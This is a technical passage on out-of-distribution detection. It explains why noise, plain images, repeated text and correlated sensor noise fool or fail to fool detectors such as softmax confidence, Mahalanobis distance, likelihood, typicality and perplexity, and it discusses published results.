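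A year later, Liang and colleagues compared softmax confidence with ODIN, which modifies it in two ways. ODIN divides the logits by a number called the temperature, up to 1000, before applying the softmax function. It also changes every pixel slightly in the direction that raises the network's confidence, which tends to help familiar images more than unfamiliar ones. These are their AUROCs for two networks, with the range over five sets of photographs for comparison:

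| Network and ID data | Detector | Uniform noise | Gaussian noise | Photographs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-10 | Softmax confidence | 0.965 | 0.975 | 0.941–0.954 |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-10 | ODIN | 0.999 | 1.000 | 0.982–0.992 |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-100 | Softmax confidence | 0.832 | 0.818 | 0.699–0.837 |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-100 | ODIN | 0.995 | 0.996 | 0.901–0.971 |
| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-10 | Softmax confidence | 0.992 | 0.995 | 0.910–0.945 |
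| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-10 | ODIN | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.921–0.959 |
| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-100 | Softmax confidence | 0.841 | 0.843 | 0.722–0.820 |
| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-100 | ODIN | 0.991 | 0.985 | 0.840–0.920 |

ODIN scored higher on noise than on any of the photograph sets, for both networks and both ID datasets. But Liang and colleagues chose its temperature and pixel change separately for each OOD set, using 1,000 images held out from that set, so the near-perfect scores on noise come from a detector tuned on noise. The paper reports, however, that the choice of tuning images seems to matter little.

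Hendrycks and Gimpel trained a second detector, an extra network that learns to tell clean training images from distorted ones. It raised the AUROC for digits against Gaussian noise from 0.88 to 1.00, but the distortions it was trained on included Gaussian noise.

### Why noise is easy to recognise

In a photograph, two neighbouring pixels usually show the same surface, so their values are strongly correlated. In noise, the true correlation is zero. A 32 × 32 colour image has 2,976 pairs of horizontal neighbours, counting each colour separately, so the correlation measured in a noise image has a standard error of only about 1/√2976 ≈ 0.018. A photograph with a correlation of 0.5, which would be unusually low, is still 27 standard errors from zero. A detector that used only this correlation would have an AUROC of practically 1 on uniform noise, even though it couldn't distinguish photographs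 of different objects.

Sensor readings also depend on one another. Suppose two thermometers sit side by side and their readings, scaled to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, have a correlation of 0.99. The Mahalanobis score M(x) of a normal pair of readings is 2 on average. If both thermometers start returning independent random numbers with the same mean and standard deviation, the average becomes

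$$\frac{2}{1-0.99^2} \approx 100$$

The readings look abnormal only when considered together. If the thermometers had been in separate buildings and their readings unrelated, the average would have stayed at 2 and the fault could not have been detected from the score. Noise is easy to detect only when the elements of familiar inputs are related, because it breaks those relations.

### A proof for random tokens

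With text, and with perplexity as the score, it is possible to prove that noise is easy. Suppose a language model has a vocabulary of V tokens and gives the next token v a probability q(v), based on the text so far. Its loss on a token is −ln q(v), and perplexity is the exponential of the average loss. A random token is equally likely to be any of the V tokens, whatever came before it, so the expected loss is

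$$-\frac{1}{V}\sum_{v} \ln q(v) \;\ge\; -\ln\Big(\frac{1}{V}\sum_{v} q(v)\Big) = -\ln\frac{1}{V} = \ln V$$

The inequality holds because an average of logarithms is never greater than the logarithm of the average (Jensen's inequality). The next step uses the fact that the probabilities q(v) sum to 1. The bound applies at every position, so it also applies to the average over the whole text. For a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, ln V is about 10.8 nats (the unit of loss when the logarithm is natural), which corresponds to a perplexity of 50,000.

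A model that gave every token in a vocabulary of size V the same probability would have a loss of ln V, here 10.8 nats per token, on any text, random or not. Training reduces the loss on text like the training data, so a model that has learned anything about language averages less than 10.8 nats on such text. For example, a model that gives each token of a customer's message a probability of 1/20 has a loss of 3.0 nats per token.

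The bound applies to the average over many random texts, so a single one could score lower. But the probabilities a model assigns to all V^T possible texts of T tokens add up to 1, so at most V^T·e^(−c) of them can have a probability of e^c/V^T or more, which means a total loss at least c nats below T ln V. The chance that a random text is one of these is at most e^(−c). For a random text of 100 tokens to have an average loss of 3.0 nats, c would have to be about 782, and the chance of that is less than 1 in 10^339.

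This holds for every language model, regardless of how it was trained. But if the tester draws tokens in proportion to how often customers use them, the lower bound falls from ln V to the entropy of those frequencies, and random text becomes somewhat harder to distinguish from real messages. The proof covers only perplexity, not the softmax confidence of the retailer's monitor or the Mahalanobis distance of its activations.

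### Noise that gets past a detector

A detector can't use an obvious difference between noise and real inputs if its score doesn't depend on that difference. A classifier's confidence depends on the features that separate its classes, and these may not include the correlation between neighbouring pixels.

In the CIFAR-100 results of Liang and colleagues, softmax confidence on the Wide ResNet detected noise better than any set of photographs when measured by AUROC, but worse than all of them when measured by miss rate. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, it missed 98% of uniform noise and 99% of Gaussian noise, compared with 67% to 83% of the photographs, depending on the set.

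A likely explanation is that noise images all look nearly the same to the network. An average over many independent pixels comes out almost the same every time, so the scores of noise images may fall in a narrow band. If every noise image had the same score and 16% of ID images scored higher, the AUROC would be 0.84, but a threshold that flags only 5% of ID images would miss all of the noise. The measured values for Gaussian noise, an AUROC of 0.843 and a miss rate of 99.2%, are very close to this extreme case. ODIN reduced the miss rate on noise to 1% or less for both networks, so the classifier did contain the information needed to detect noise, though ODIN was tuned on noise.

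Speech experiments by Hendrycks and Gimpel suggest that softmax confidence falls when noise disrupts the classifier's own task, so a robust classifier can be a poor noise detector. They mixed recordings of streets, restaurants and other noisy places into spoken sentences. These recordings are not independent noise, but they distort the input in a similar way. For a network that transcribed whole sentences, the noise more than doubled the transcription errors, and softmax confidence detected it with an AUROC of at least 0.98. Another network, which labelled short slices of sound, had an error rate of about 30% with or without the noise. Its AUROC was only 0.68 for restaurant noise and 0.70 for car noise.

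### Confidence far from the training data

In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved that a large family of networks becomes more certain, not less, the further an input is from anything they were trained on.

A ReLU is a unit that leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. As long as no unit in the network switches between these two states, every logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant. The units therefore divide the space of inputs into a finite number of regions with flat sides, and within one region the logit of class k is

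$$f_k(x) = v_k \cdot x + a_k$$

Now multiply an input x by an ever larger number α. The input αx moves outwards along a straight line. There are only finitely many regions and each is convex, so the line must eventually enter a region that it never leaves. From then on, the difference between the logits of classes k and j is

$$f_k(\alpha x) - f_j(\alpha x) = \alpha\,(v_k - v_j)\cdot x + (a_k - a_j)$$

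For the class with the largest v_k · x, the difference between its logit and every other class's logit grows in proportion to α, so its softmax probability approaches 1 as α increases. With two classes and a logit difference of 0.1α, the probability is 52% at α = 1, 73% at α = 10 and 99.3% at α = 50.

The theorem requires that no two classes have the same vector v_k within a region, which Hein and colleagues consider a very weak condition. It then holds for almost every direction x, except those in which two classes tie exactly. A temperature doesn't help, because dividing the logits by 1000 only means that α has to be 1000 times larger. Hein and colleagues also prove that a radial basis function network, whose units respond only to inputs near a training example, avoids the problem by giving all classes roughly equal probability far from the data.

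The theorem requires inputs that can grow without limit, so, as the paper notes, it doesn't apply directly to images, whose pixel values stay between 0 and 1. It therefore doesn't explain the CIFAR-100 results. It also doesn't cover today's language models, because their inputs come from a finite vocabulary and their layers contain operations that are not piecewise linear. It is more relevant to a ReLU network that receives raw sensor readings, where a fault could produce an enormous number.

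The theorem also concerns only confidence, not detectors in general. If a ReLU network's logits grow in proportion to α, the activations feeding its last layer must grow too. The Mahalanobis score then increases roughly with α², so it would flag the inputs on which confidence fails.

To reduce the overconfidence on images, Hein and colleagues made half of each training batch noise and trained the network to give all classes equal probability on it. They made the noise by blurring uniform noise and photographs with shuffled pixels, so that neighbouring pixels were correlated. Networks trained this way can pass a test on randomly drawn noise and still fail on images very close to it, because a search near the noise images found some on which the networks were highly confident. The final method therefore searches around each noise image during training, changing pixel values by up to 0.3, and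 trains on the image it finds on which the network is most confident.

### The NINCO unit tests

The largest comparison here comes from Bitterwolf and colleagues, who published NINCO, a set of photographs for testing detectors on ImageNet classifiers. They also provide 17 "OOD unit tests", each with 400 synthetic images that any good detector should flag. They set the threshold at a false-alarm rate of 5% and suggest counting a test as failed if the detector misses more than 10% of the images.

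Only four of the 17 unit tests are noise in the sense used here: uniform, Gaussian and Rademacher noise, and shuffled pixels. Eight show plain colours, stripes or blocks of colour, including entirely black and entirely white images. The other five blur noise or shuffled pixels into smooth patterns or blobs. A detector reported to have "failed the unit tests" may therefore have passed all four noise tests.

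Bitterwolf and colleagues tested the detectors on 26 trained classifiers. Mahalanobis distance, relative Mahalanobis distance and ViM did particularly badly, each failing several tests on at least 21 of the classifiers. Relative Mahalanobis distance subtracts the distance to a single bell curve, fitted to all classes together, from the Mahalanobis distance. ViM combines the logits with a measure of how far the activations stray from the directions in which the training data mostly vary.

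The table gives miss rates in percent on seven of the tests for two types of classifier, the vision transformer (ViT) and ConvNeXt. "Pretrained" means the network was first trained on ImageNet-21k, a larger collection with about 21,000 categories. The cosine detector measures the angle between an image's activations and the nearest class mean, ignoring the activation vector's length.

| Classifier | Detector | Black | White | Grey | Horizontal stripes | Smooth noise | Rademacher noise | Single colour |
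| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ViT, pretrained | Softmax confidence | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| ViT, pretrained | ViM | 0 | 100 | 46 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| ViT, pretrained | Mahalanobis | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| ViT, pretrained | Cosine | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| ConvNeXt | Softmax confidence | 0 | 0 | 0 | 60.5 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| ConvNeXt | ViM | 100 | 100 | 100 | 98 | 24.5 | 100 | 100 |
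| ConvNeXt | Mahalanobis | 100 | 100 | 100 | 87.5 | 27.5 | 100 | 100 |
| ConvNeXt | Cosine | 0 | 0 | 0 | 27.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| ConvNeXt, pretrained | Softmax confidence | 0 | 0 | 0 | 13.5 | 2.2 | 0 | 0 |
| ConvNeXt, pretrained | ViM | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 41.2 | 0.5 |
| ConvNeXt, pretrained | Mahalanobis | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 42.5 | 2.8 |
| ConvNeXt, pretrained | Cosine | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

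Only the Rademacher column is independent noise, and its results show that noise is not always easy to detect. On the ConvNeXt without pretraining, Mahalanobis distance missed every Rademacher image, while softmax confidence, the older and simpler score, detected them all.

Detection also depends on the kind of noise. On the pretrained ConvNeXt, Mahalanobis distance missed 42.5% of Rademacher noise but only 0.8% of Gaussian noise, 0.2% of uniform noise and none of the shuffled photographs. Someone who tested only uniform noise would have reported almost perfect noise detection.

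The same formula can also pass on one network and fail on another. Mahalanobis distance missed nothing in the table on the ViT, so a result for it is of little use unless the tester names the classifier. The cosine detector did well on all three networks in the table, apart from the stripes, and failed several tests on only 7 of the 26 classifiers. It uses much the same activations and class means as Mahalanobis distance but ignores the length of the activation vectors and the covariance matrix, so one or both of these probably cause part of the trouble with Mahalanobis distance.

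### What a noise test can show

A single failure on noise refutes the claim that a detector flags whatever is far from its training data. Some failures would also matter in practice. Bitterwolf and colleagues point out that a broken or covered camera could produce black, white or grey images. If the retailer's perplexity detector failed on long random messages, the cause would almost certainly be a software error, such as a score with the wrong sign, because the proof rules out this failure in a correctly implemented detector.

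A detector that fails a unit test can still work well on other inputs. Relative Mahalanobis distance did poorly on the unit tests, but on NINCO's photographs it was the best or nearly the best detector for most classifiers. An operator could reasonably keep it and add a separate check for blank images.

Passing the tests is much weaker evidence than failing them, because detectors that pass can perform very differently on photographs. On the pretrained ViT, Mahalanobis distance passed all 17 tests without a recorded miss and was the best of all the detectors on the photographs. It still missed 27.5% of the photographs on average over 64 categories, and 84% of the doughnuts, which the classifier tends to confuse with bagels. A nearest-neighbour detector on the same network also passed all 17 tests, missing at most 4.8% of the inputs in any of them, but it missed 62.7% of the photographs, more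 than the 51.9% that softmax confidence missed.

Noise results should therefore stay out of any average, because they would only raise the score. Bitterwolf and colleagues report the number of failed unit tests separately for this reason. Noise results also need caution when the noise was used to tune the detector. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Liang, Hou and colleagues, 2025) uses random noise and blends of in-distribution examples as simulated OOD data to choose a setting of its detector, then tests the detector on photographs, including NINCO's. Testing it on the same simulated data would mostly have measured how well the tuning worked.

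## Structured inputs that a detector scores as familiar

An AUROC below 0.5 means a detector tends to score unfamiliar inputs as more familiar than inputs from the training source. Plain images and repeated sentences often cause this, because several common scores measure how predictable an input is, and regular inputs are easy to predict. Other regular inputs have the same distribution of scores as inputs from the training source, which makes the AUROC exactly 0.5.

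### The peak of a bell curve

A likelihood detector fits a probability density p(x) to the training data and uses −ln p(x) as its score, so improbable inputs score high. Perplexity is the equivalent score for text. A likelihood detector can fail even if its density is exactly right.

Suppose that ID images have 32 × 32 pixels in three colours, and that each of the 3,072 values is an independent draw from N(0,1). Real images look nothing like this, but the example has an exact solution. The log-density of an image is

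$$\ln p(x) = -\frac{3072}{2}\ln 2\pi - \frac{1}{2}\lVert x\rVert^2$$

so the detector ranks images by their distance from the origin. For a typical image, ‖x‖² is close to 3,072, because each value adds 1 on average. For the all-zero vector, a completely even image, it is 0. The even image therefore has a log-density about 1,536 nats above that of a typical image. The standard deviation among ID images is only 39 nats, so practically every ID image scores as less familiar than the even one, and the AUROC is 0.

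Noise with twice the standard deviation lies further out than the ID images, so its log-density is about 4,608 nats lower than theirs and the AUROC is practically 1. Noise with half the standard deviation has a log-density about 1,152 nats higher than theirs, and the AUROC is practically 0. Pooling evenly shaded images with an equal number of noise images at twice the standard deviation would give an AUROC of 0.5, the same as random guessing.

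The density is highest at the origin, but the region around it has very little volume. The volume of a thin shell grows with the 3,071st power of its radius, which outweighs the falling density up to a radius of √3072 ≈ 55.4. Almost all ID images lie at a distance of between 53 and 58 from the origin. Information theorists call this region the typical set, the set of inputs whose −ln p(x) is close to its average, the entropy.

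### House numbers that outrank the training photographs

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, found the same kind of failure with real images. They used Glow, a normalizing flow, which is an invertible network that turns each image into a vector of the same size. Training pushes these vectors towards a standard Gaussian. The density of an image can then be computed exactly from the density of its vector and how much the network stretches space around the image.

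Likelihood here is measured in bits per dimension, which is −log₂ p(x) divided by the number of values in the image. A lower number means a more likely image.

| Flow trained on | Images | Bits per dimension |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 (animals and vehicles) | New CIFAR-10 photographs | 3.46 |
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers (SVHN) | 2.39 |
| CIFAR-10 | Plain grey | 0.59 |
| CIFAR-10 | Random pixels | 15.77 |
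| FashionMNIST (clothing) | New clothing images | 2.96 |
| FashionMNIST | Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 1.83 |
| FashionMNIST | Plain black | 0.34 |
| FashionMNIST | Random pixels | 8.69 |

The flow's log-likelihoods for CIFAR-10 and the house-number images differ by 1.08 bits for each of 3,072 values, or about 2,300 nats per image. Random pixels would have been an easy test for the same flow.

The failure depends on which dataset is in-distribution. In *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, Kim and Yoon (2026) measured an AUROC of 0.03 for a different flow trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on house numbers. The AUROC was 0.997 when they trained on house numbers and tested on CIFAR-10.

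Nalisnick and colleagues also saw the problem in two other kinds of generative model, PixelCNNs and variational autoencoders. Averaging the likelihoods of five flows hardly changed the result, and stopping training early would not have helped, because the house numbers had higher likelihoods throughout training. *Likelihood-based Out-of-Distribution Detection with Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2023) reports that an image's simplicity also strongly affects diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise.

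### Variance, complexity and entropy

Nalisnick and colleagues explained the result by the variance of the pixels. The house numbers in SVHN and the photographs in CIFAR-10 have similar average pixel values, but the house numbers vary less in all three colour channels. They wrote that SVHN "sits inside of" CIFAR-10, as half-strength noise does in the Gaussian example. For flows that stretch space equally everywhere, an approximate calculation predicts that the dataset with the smaller variance gets the higher likelihood, whatever weights the network has learned. To check this, they reduced the variance by moving pixel values towards mid-grey, and the likelihood of both datasets rose.

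Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019), in *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models*, attributed the problem to complexity, because simple images are easy to predict. In one of their experiments, described by Salehi and colleagues, they started from random noise and repeatedly averaged neighbouring pixels, which made the image simpler at each step. Averaging independent pixels also reduces their variance, so the experiment is consistent with either complexity or variance as the explanation.

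An identity from information theory covers both. Let P be the ID distribution, Q the OOD one, and p the model's density. Then

$$\mathbb{E}_P[\ln p] - \mathbb{E}_Q[\ln p] = D(Q\Vert p) - D(P\Vert p) + H(Q) - H(P)$$

where H is the entropy and D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how badly p fits a distribution. A perfect model has D(P‖p) = 0. It still gives the OOD inputs a higher average log-density if their entropy is lower than that of the ID inputs by more than D(Q‖p). For half-strength noise in the Gaussian example, D(Q‖p) is 977 nats and the entropy is 2,129 nats lower, which leaves the 1,152 nats calculated above.

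Kim and Yoon tested the role of entropy by adding faint Gaussian noise to house-number images. Without the noise, most of these images scored as more familiar than CIFAR-10 images by likelihood. The AUROC rose to nearly 1 once the noise had a standard deviation of about 0.01 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, which is two or three of the usual 256 levels. This noise is too faint to change how a person reads the digits. A tester using house-number photos from a slightly grainy camera might therefore have missed the problem.

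Researchers still disagree about how much of the failure comes from the typical set and how much from errors in the models. The typical-set explanation fits the fact that a flow trained on CIFAR-10 never generates images that look like house numbers, even though it assigns them a higher likelihood than its own training data. This would be expected if such images had high density but occupied a region of tiny volume. However, *The Signal in the Noise* (Bomatter, Geary and Gouk, 2026) cites work by Lily Zhang, Mark Goldstein and Rajesh Ranganath, who attribute the failure to errors in the estimated densities instead. The Gaussian example proves that a perfect model can fail in this way, but not that real flows, which are imperfect, fail for the same reason.

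### Corrections to the likelihood

Serrà and colleagues correct for complexity by compressing each image with an ordinary compressor such as PNG and subtracting the compressed size, in bits per dimension, from the model's bits per dimension. Suppose a photograph takes 3.5 bits per dimension under the flow and 6 under PNG, while a house number takes 2.4 and 4. The house number's corrected score of −1.6 is higher than the photograph's −2.5, so the house number now counts as less familiar. The compressor acts as a second, general-purpose model of images, which makes the score a likelihood ratio. Other likelihood-ratio methods use a trained network as the second model, for example one trained on perturbed copies of the ID images.

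Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, proposed checking whether inputs belong to the typical set. For a single input, the score is

$$T(x) = \big|-\ln p(x) - H\big|$$

where H is the model's entropy, which they estimate by averaging −ln p over the training data. An input scores high if its likelihood is unusually low or unusually high. They designed the test for batches of inputs, for which it averages −ln p over the batch before subtracting H, and they set the threshold by resampling ID data that they had kept out of training.

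In the Gaussian example, the all-zero image has a typicality score of 1,536, while ID images average about 31, so the test detects it easily. An image in which every value is 1 is just as uniform, but its ‖x‖² is exactly 3,072, so its typicality score is 0. No ID image can score lower, and the AUROC is 0. Nalisnick and colleagues acknowledge that their test can fail in this way, because it can't reliably reject a distribution whose typical set lies inside the model's. They also found that the test's success on the same pair of datasets varied drastically between generative models.

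*A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) points out that these corrections all reduce the model's output to one or a few numbers derived from the likelihood. Very different inputs can share those numbers.

### Likelihood, typicality and a goodness-of-fit test

SITN, a method from Bomatter and colleagues, keeps more of the information. It uses a flow to turn an image into a vector, then uses two statistics to test whether its elements look like independent draws from N(0,1). The Anderson–Darling statistic compares the sorted values with a standard normal distribution, so it responds to a wrong mean, variance or shape. The other statistic measures how unevenly the signal's power is spread over frequencies, and it rises when the values are correlated. SITN uses whichever statistic is more extreme relative to ID images.

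The Gaussian example shows what each method can detect in principle. These AUROCs follow from the formulas, assuming a perfect model:

| Test input | Likelihood | Typicality | SITN |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Noise, double strength | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Noise, half strength | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| All values 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| All values 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| An ID image with its values sorted | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

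Sorting the values in a noise input turns it into a smooth gradient without changing ‖x‖², so its likelihood and typicality stay the same. The Anderson–Darling statistic doesn't depend on the order of the values either, and only the frequency statistic detects the gradient.

Bomatter and his co-authors then trained flows on real images and tested them on other datasets, including CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits. The AUROCs were much less tidy:

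| ID data | OOD data | Likelihood | Complexity correction | Typicality | SITN |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 0.11 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.95 |
| CIFAR-10 | Faces | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.42 | 0.67 |
| House numbers | CIFAR-10 | 0.98 | 0.73 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| House numbers | Faces | 1.00 | 0.88 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Faces | CIFAR-10 | 0.73 | 0.22 | 0.69 | 0.91 |
| Faces | House numbers | 0.18 | 0.08 | 0.66 | 0.99 |

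Typicality corrected much of the failure on house numbers but did worse than chance on faces when CIFAR-10 was the in-distribution dataset. The likelihoods of faces and CIFAR-10 images overlap, and the faces' likelihoods are more concentrated, so they are often closer to the CIFAR-10 average than those of CIFAR-10 images are. SITN was best or nearly best on every pair of datasets, although its AUROC of 0.67 on faces is still weak.

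The same researchers tested the CIFAR-10 flow on altered CIFAR-10 photographs. With added Gaussian noise, plain likelihood had an AUROC of 1.00 and SITN had 0.91. The figures were 0.20 and 0.75 on blurred photographs, and 0.19 and 0.60 on photographs with reduced contrast. Over all 19 alterations, likelihood averaged 0.59 and SITN averaged 0.85.

SITN's flow often fails to turn a large, uniform background into Gaussian noise, even when the photograph comes from CIFAR-10, and the Anderson–Darling statistic then raises a false alarm. Typicality likewise scored simple CIFAR-10 images with plain backgrounds as the least familiar, because these have the highest likelihoods.

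Kim and Yoon compared likelihood with several corrections on ten pairs of datasets. A likelihood ratio raised the AUROC for CIFAR-10 against house numbers from 0.03 to 0.85. For handwritten digits against clothing, plain likelihood scored 0.98, but the ratio lowered this to 0.09 and the complexity correction lowered it to 0.34. On the same pair, typicality scored 0.006 when based on distance from the origin and 0.97 when based on entropy.

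The two papers also report very different results for the complexity correction. With faces as ID and house numbers as OOD, Kim and Yoon report an AUROC of 0.80, while Bomatter and his colleagues report 0.08. The teams used different flows, and details such as the compressor may have differed too. One team's result is therefore weak evidence of how another team's implementation of the correction will perform.

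Kim and Yoon's own method adds Gaussian noise to each image before calculating its likelihood, with more noise for images that resemble the training data less. They score the resemblance with a network trained on ImageNet. The method's AUROC was above 0.92 on all ten pairs, including 0.99 for CIFAR-10 against house numbers. But the flow did just as well when they gave it only the noise, without the image, and the resemblance score alone reached 0.995 on that pair. Most of the improvement probably comes from the ImageNet network. Kim and Yoon don't claim to beat the resemblance score, though their method did better in a simulation where they made that score much less reliable.

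### Repeated, shuffled and fluent text

A language model that has just read a sentence several times can predict the next copy almost perfectly. Suppose a test input repeats the retailer's message "Where is my parcel?" 50 times, and the first copy has a perplexity of 50. If the model gives every token in the other 49 copies a probability of 95%, the perplexity of the whole text is about 1.14. A detector based on perplexity would score this text as far more familiar than an ordinary message with a perplexity of 20.

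Wang, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Perplexity by PLM Is Unreliable for Evaluating Text Quality*, measured the effect with the large version of GPT-2. They took 2,786 passages from Wikipedia articles and repeated the last few tokens of each:

| Repetition | Mean length in tokens | Mean perplexity | Passages whose perplexity rose |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 87 | 412 | – |
| Last token, once | 88 | 235 | 70% |
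| Last token, 12 times | 99 | 35 | 0.4% |
| Last 10 tokens, once | 96 | 36 | 2.4% |
| Last 10 tokens, 3 times | 114 | 14 | 0% |
| Last 10 tokens, 12 times | 196 | 4.8 | 0% |

A few very short passages with enormous perplexities dominate the mean, so it can fall even when most passages become less predictable, as in the second row. The last column is more informative. Wang and colleagues did not calculate AUROCs, but three repetitions of ten tokens lowered the perplexity of every passage. Comparing the original passages with themselves would give an AUROC of 0.5, and lowering every OOD score can't raise it. With the original passages as ID and the repeated ones as OOD, perplexity therefore has an AUROC of at most 0.5, and probably much less.

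Repeating a passage lowers its perplexity partly by making it longer, since longer passages tend to have lower perplexity even without repetition. To isolate the effect of repetition, a tester should compare texts of equal length.

Shuffling the words of a real message has the opposite effect, at least for long messages. A message of 100 different tokens has 100! possible orders, and the model's probabilities for them sum to at most 1. By the same argument as for random tokens, the average loss over all orders is at least ln(100!)/100 ≈ 3.6 nats per token, which corresponds to a perplexity of 38. The actual perplexity should be much higher, because the model must also predict which words occur. For a message of 20 different tokens, the bound is only 8.3, which is too low to establish this effect. A detector that only counts words would have an AUROC of exactly 0.5 on shuffled messages, since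 shuffling leaves every count unchanged.

Perplexity can make fluent text on an unfamiliar subject look either familiar or unfamiliar. The text's average loss is H(Q) + D(Q‖p), its entropy plus its divergence from the model, so highly predictable text can have low perplexity even if the model fits it badly. For example, a standard legal disclaimer pasted into a customer's message may well be easier to predict than anything a customer would write, because customers' own writing is irregular and contains typing errors.

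Low perplexity is also poor evidence that a model has seen a text before. In *Low-Perplexity LLM-Generated Sequences and Where To Find Them*, Wuhrmann, Kucherenko and Kucharavy (2025) had the language model Pythia continue quotations from Wikipedia articles on four technical subjects. They collected 4,701 six-token sequences in which Pythia had given every token a probability of at least 90%, then searched its training data for exact copies. The search found copies of only 41% of the sequences, ranging from 25% for nuclear physics to 67% for drugs. About 21% of the sequences repeated part of the prompt. The search may have missed some copies because it split text into tokens differently from Pythia, and it did not count paraphrases. The sequences were also all Pythia's own output, which is more predictable than human writing.

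| Test text | Perplexity compared with ordinary messages | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random tokens | Far higher | Proof |
| Shuffled message | Higher if the message is long | Proof, for long messages without repeated words |
| Repeated text | Lower | Measurements on GPT-2 |
| Fluent text on another subject | Higher or lower | Depends on the subject and the ID data |

The retailer's engineers could also flag messages with unusually low perplexity, as a typicality test does. This would catch the fifty copies of "Where is my parcel?" but not every mixture of random and repeated tokens. The model's loss averages at least 10.8 nats on a random token, as calculated earlier, and about 0.05 on a repeated one. A text with roughly a quarter random tokens and the rest repetition could average 3 nats per token, the same as an ordinary message with a perplexity of 20.

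### Anomalies that only appear over time

Suppose a faulty app picks an ordinary customer message at random and sends it fifty times as separate messages. If the detector scores each message separately, the scores have the same distribution as those of ordinary messages, and the AUROC is exactly 0.5. A better formula for scoring single messages would not help, because each message is ordinary. A program that counted duplicates would find the fault.

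Sensors can fail in the same way. Let ε_t be an independent normal error at time t. White noise consists of such errors alone. In autoregressive noise of order 1, or AR(1), part of each error carries over to the next step:

$$Y_t = \phi Y_{t-1} + \varepsilon_t$$

In AR(1) noise, the variance of Y_t is the variance of ε_t divided by 1 − φ². With φ = 0.95, a tester has to reduce the standard deviation of ε_t to 0.31 for Y_t to follow N(0,1), as the white noise does. Otherwise the AR(1) noise would have about ten times the variance of the white noise, and a detector could recognise it by that alone. Once the variances match, a single reading has the same distribution in both cases, so any score calculated from it has an AUROC of exactly 0.5.

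White noise and AR(1) noise differ in their lag-1 autocorrelation, which is the correlation between each reading and the next. Over 50 steps of white noise, its estimate has a mean of about 0 and a standard deviation of about 0.14. For AR(1) noise with φ = 0.95, it is usually above 0.7, so a detector that uses it has an AUROC of practically 1. Over 10 steps, the standard deviation for white noise is about 0.32 and the two groups overlap much more. A longer window makes the alarm more reliable but delays it.

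### Correlated noise in reinforcement learning

Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues (2024) point out in *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning* that earlier tests mostly used independent noise or fixed changes such as altered gravity. A smudge on a robot's camera would instead cause a series of related errors.

There are three types of test environment. In ARTS, the agent receives only a series of noise values. ARNO adds noise to what the agent observes, as a faulty sensor would. ARNS adds noise to the state of the environment itself, which changes what happens next. ARNO uses three standard control tasks: balancing a pole on a cart (Cartpole), swinging up a jointed arm (Acrobot) and moving a robot arm to a target (Reacher). ARNS uses only Cartpole and Reacher.

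In ARNO and ARNS, the agents had already learned to act under white noise. At a random moment in each episode, the noise became correlated, with its strength unchanged. "1-step" noise is AR(1). In "2-step" noise, each value depends on the value two steps earlier:

$$Y_t = \phi Y_{t-2} + \varepsilon_t$$

Nasvytis and his co-authors compared two main detectors. PEDM uses an ensemble of neural networks to predict the next state from the current state and the agent's action, then scores the prediction error. DEXTER, their own detector, calculates many time-series statistics, including autocorrelations, from the last ten observations. An isolation forest then scores these statistics by how few random splits separate them from the training data.

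| Environment | PEDM, mean AUROC (range) | DEXTER, mean AUROC (range) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ARTS | 0.51 (0.50–0.51) | 0.86 (0.83–0.89) |
| ARNO | 0.59 (0.50–0.87) | 0.83 (0.60–0.99) |
| ARNS | 0.57 (0.50–0.66) | 0.70 (0.51–0.88) |

They also describe RIQN, an older detector that forecasts several steps ahead, but give no AUROC for it in these environments. In earlier work by other researchers, PEDM matched RIQN on one group of tests and clearly beat it on another.

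PEDM's result on ARTS matches the theory. White noise can't be forecast, so the best prediction is always the mean. The prediction error then depends only on the current reading, whose distribution stays the same when the noise becomes correlated.

PEDM did much better on Reacher with 1-step noise in ARNO, with AUROCs of 0.81 to 0.87. With 2-step noise on the same task, its AUROC fell back to 0.50 or 0.51. Neighbouring values in 2-step noise are uncorrelated, so a detector that only compares one observation with the next has almost no signal to use. DEXTER also did poorly in this case, with AUROCs of 0.60 to 0.63.

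These AUROCs don't show whether a detector scored anomalies higher or lower than normal data, because Nasvytis and colleagues report the larger of A and 1 − A, where A is the measured AUROC. A detector with an AUROC of 0.1 would appear in their tables with 0.9, but an operator could use it only by knowing in advance that anomalies get lower scores. PEDM's good results on Reacher probably do reflect higher scores for anomalies, because it detected the 1-step noise after about 20 steps when the researchers added up its scores over time and raised an alarm once the total was unusually high.

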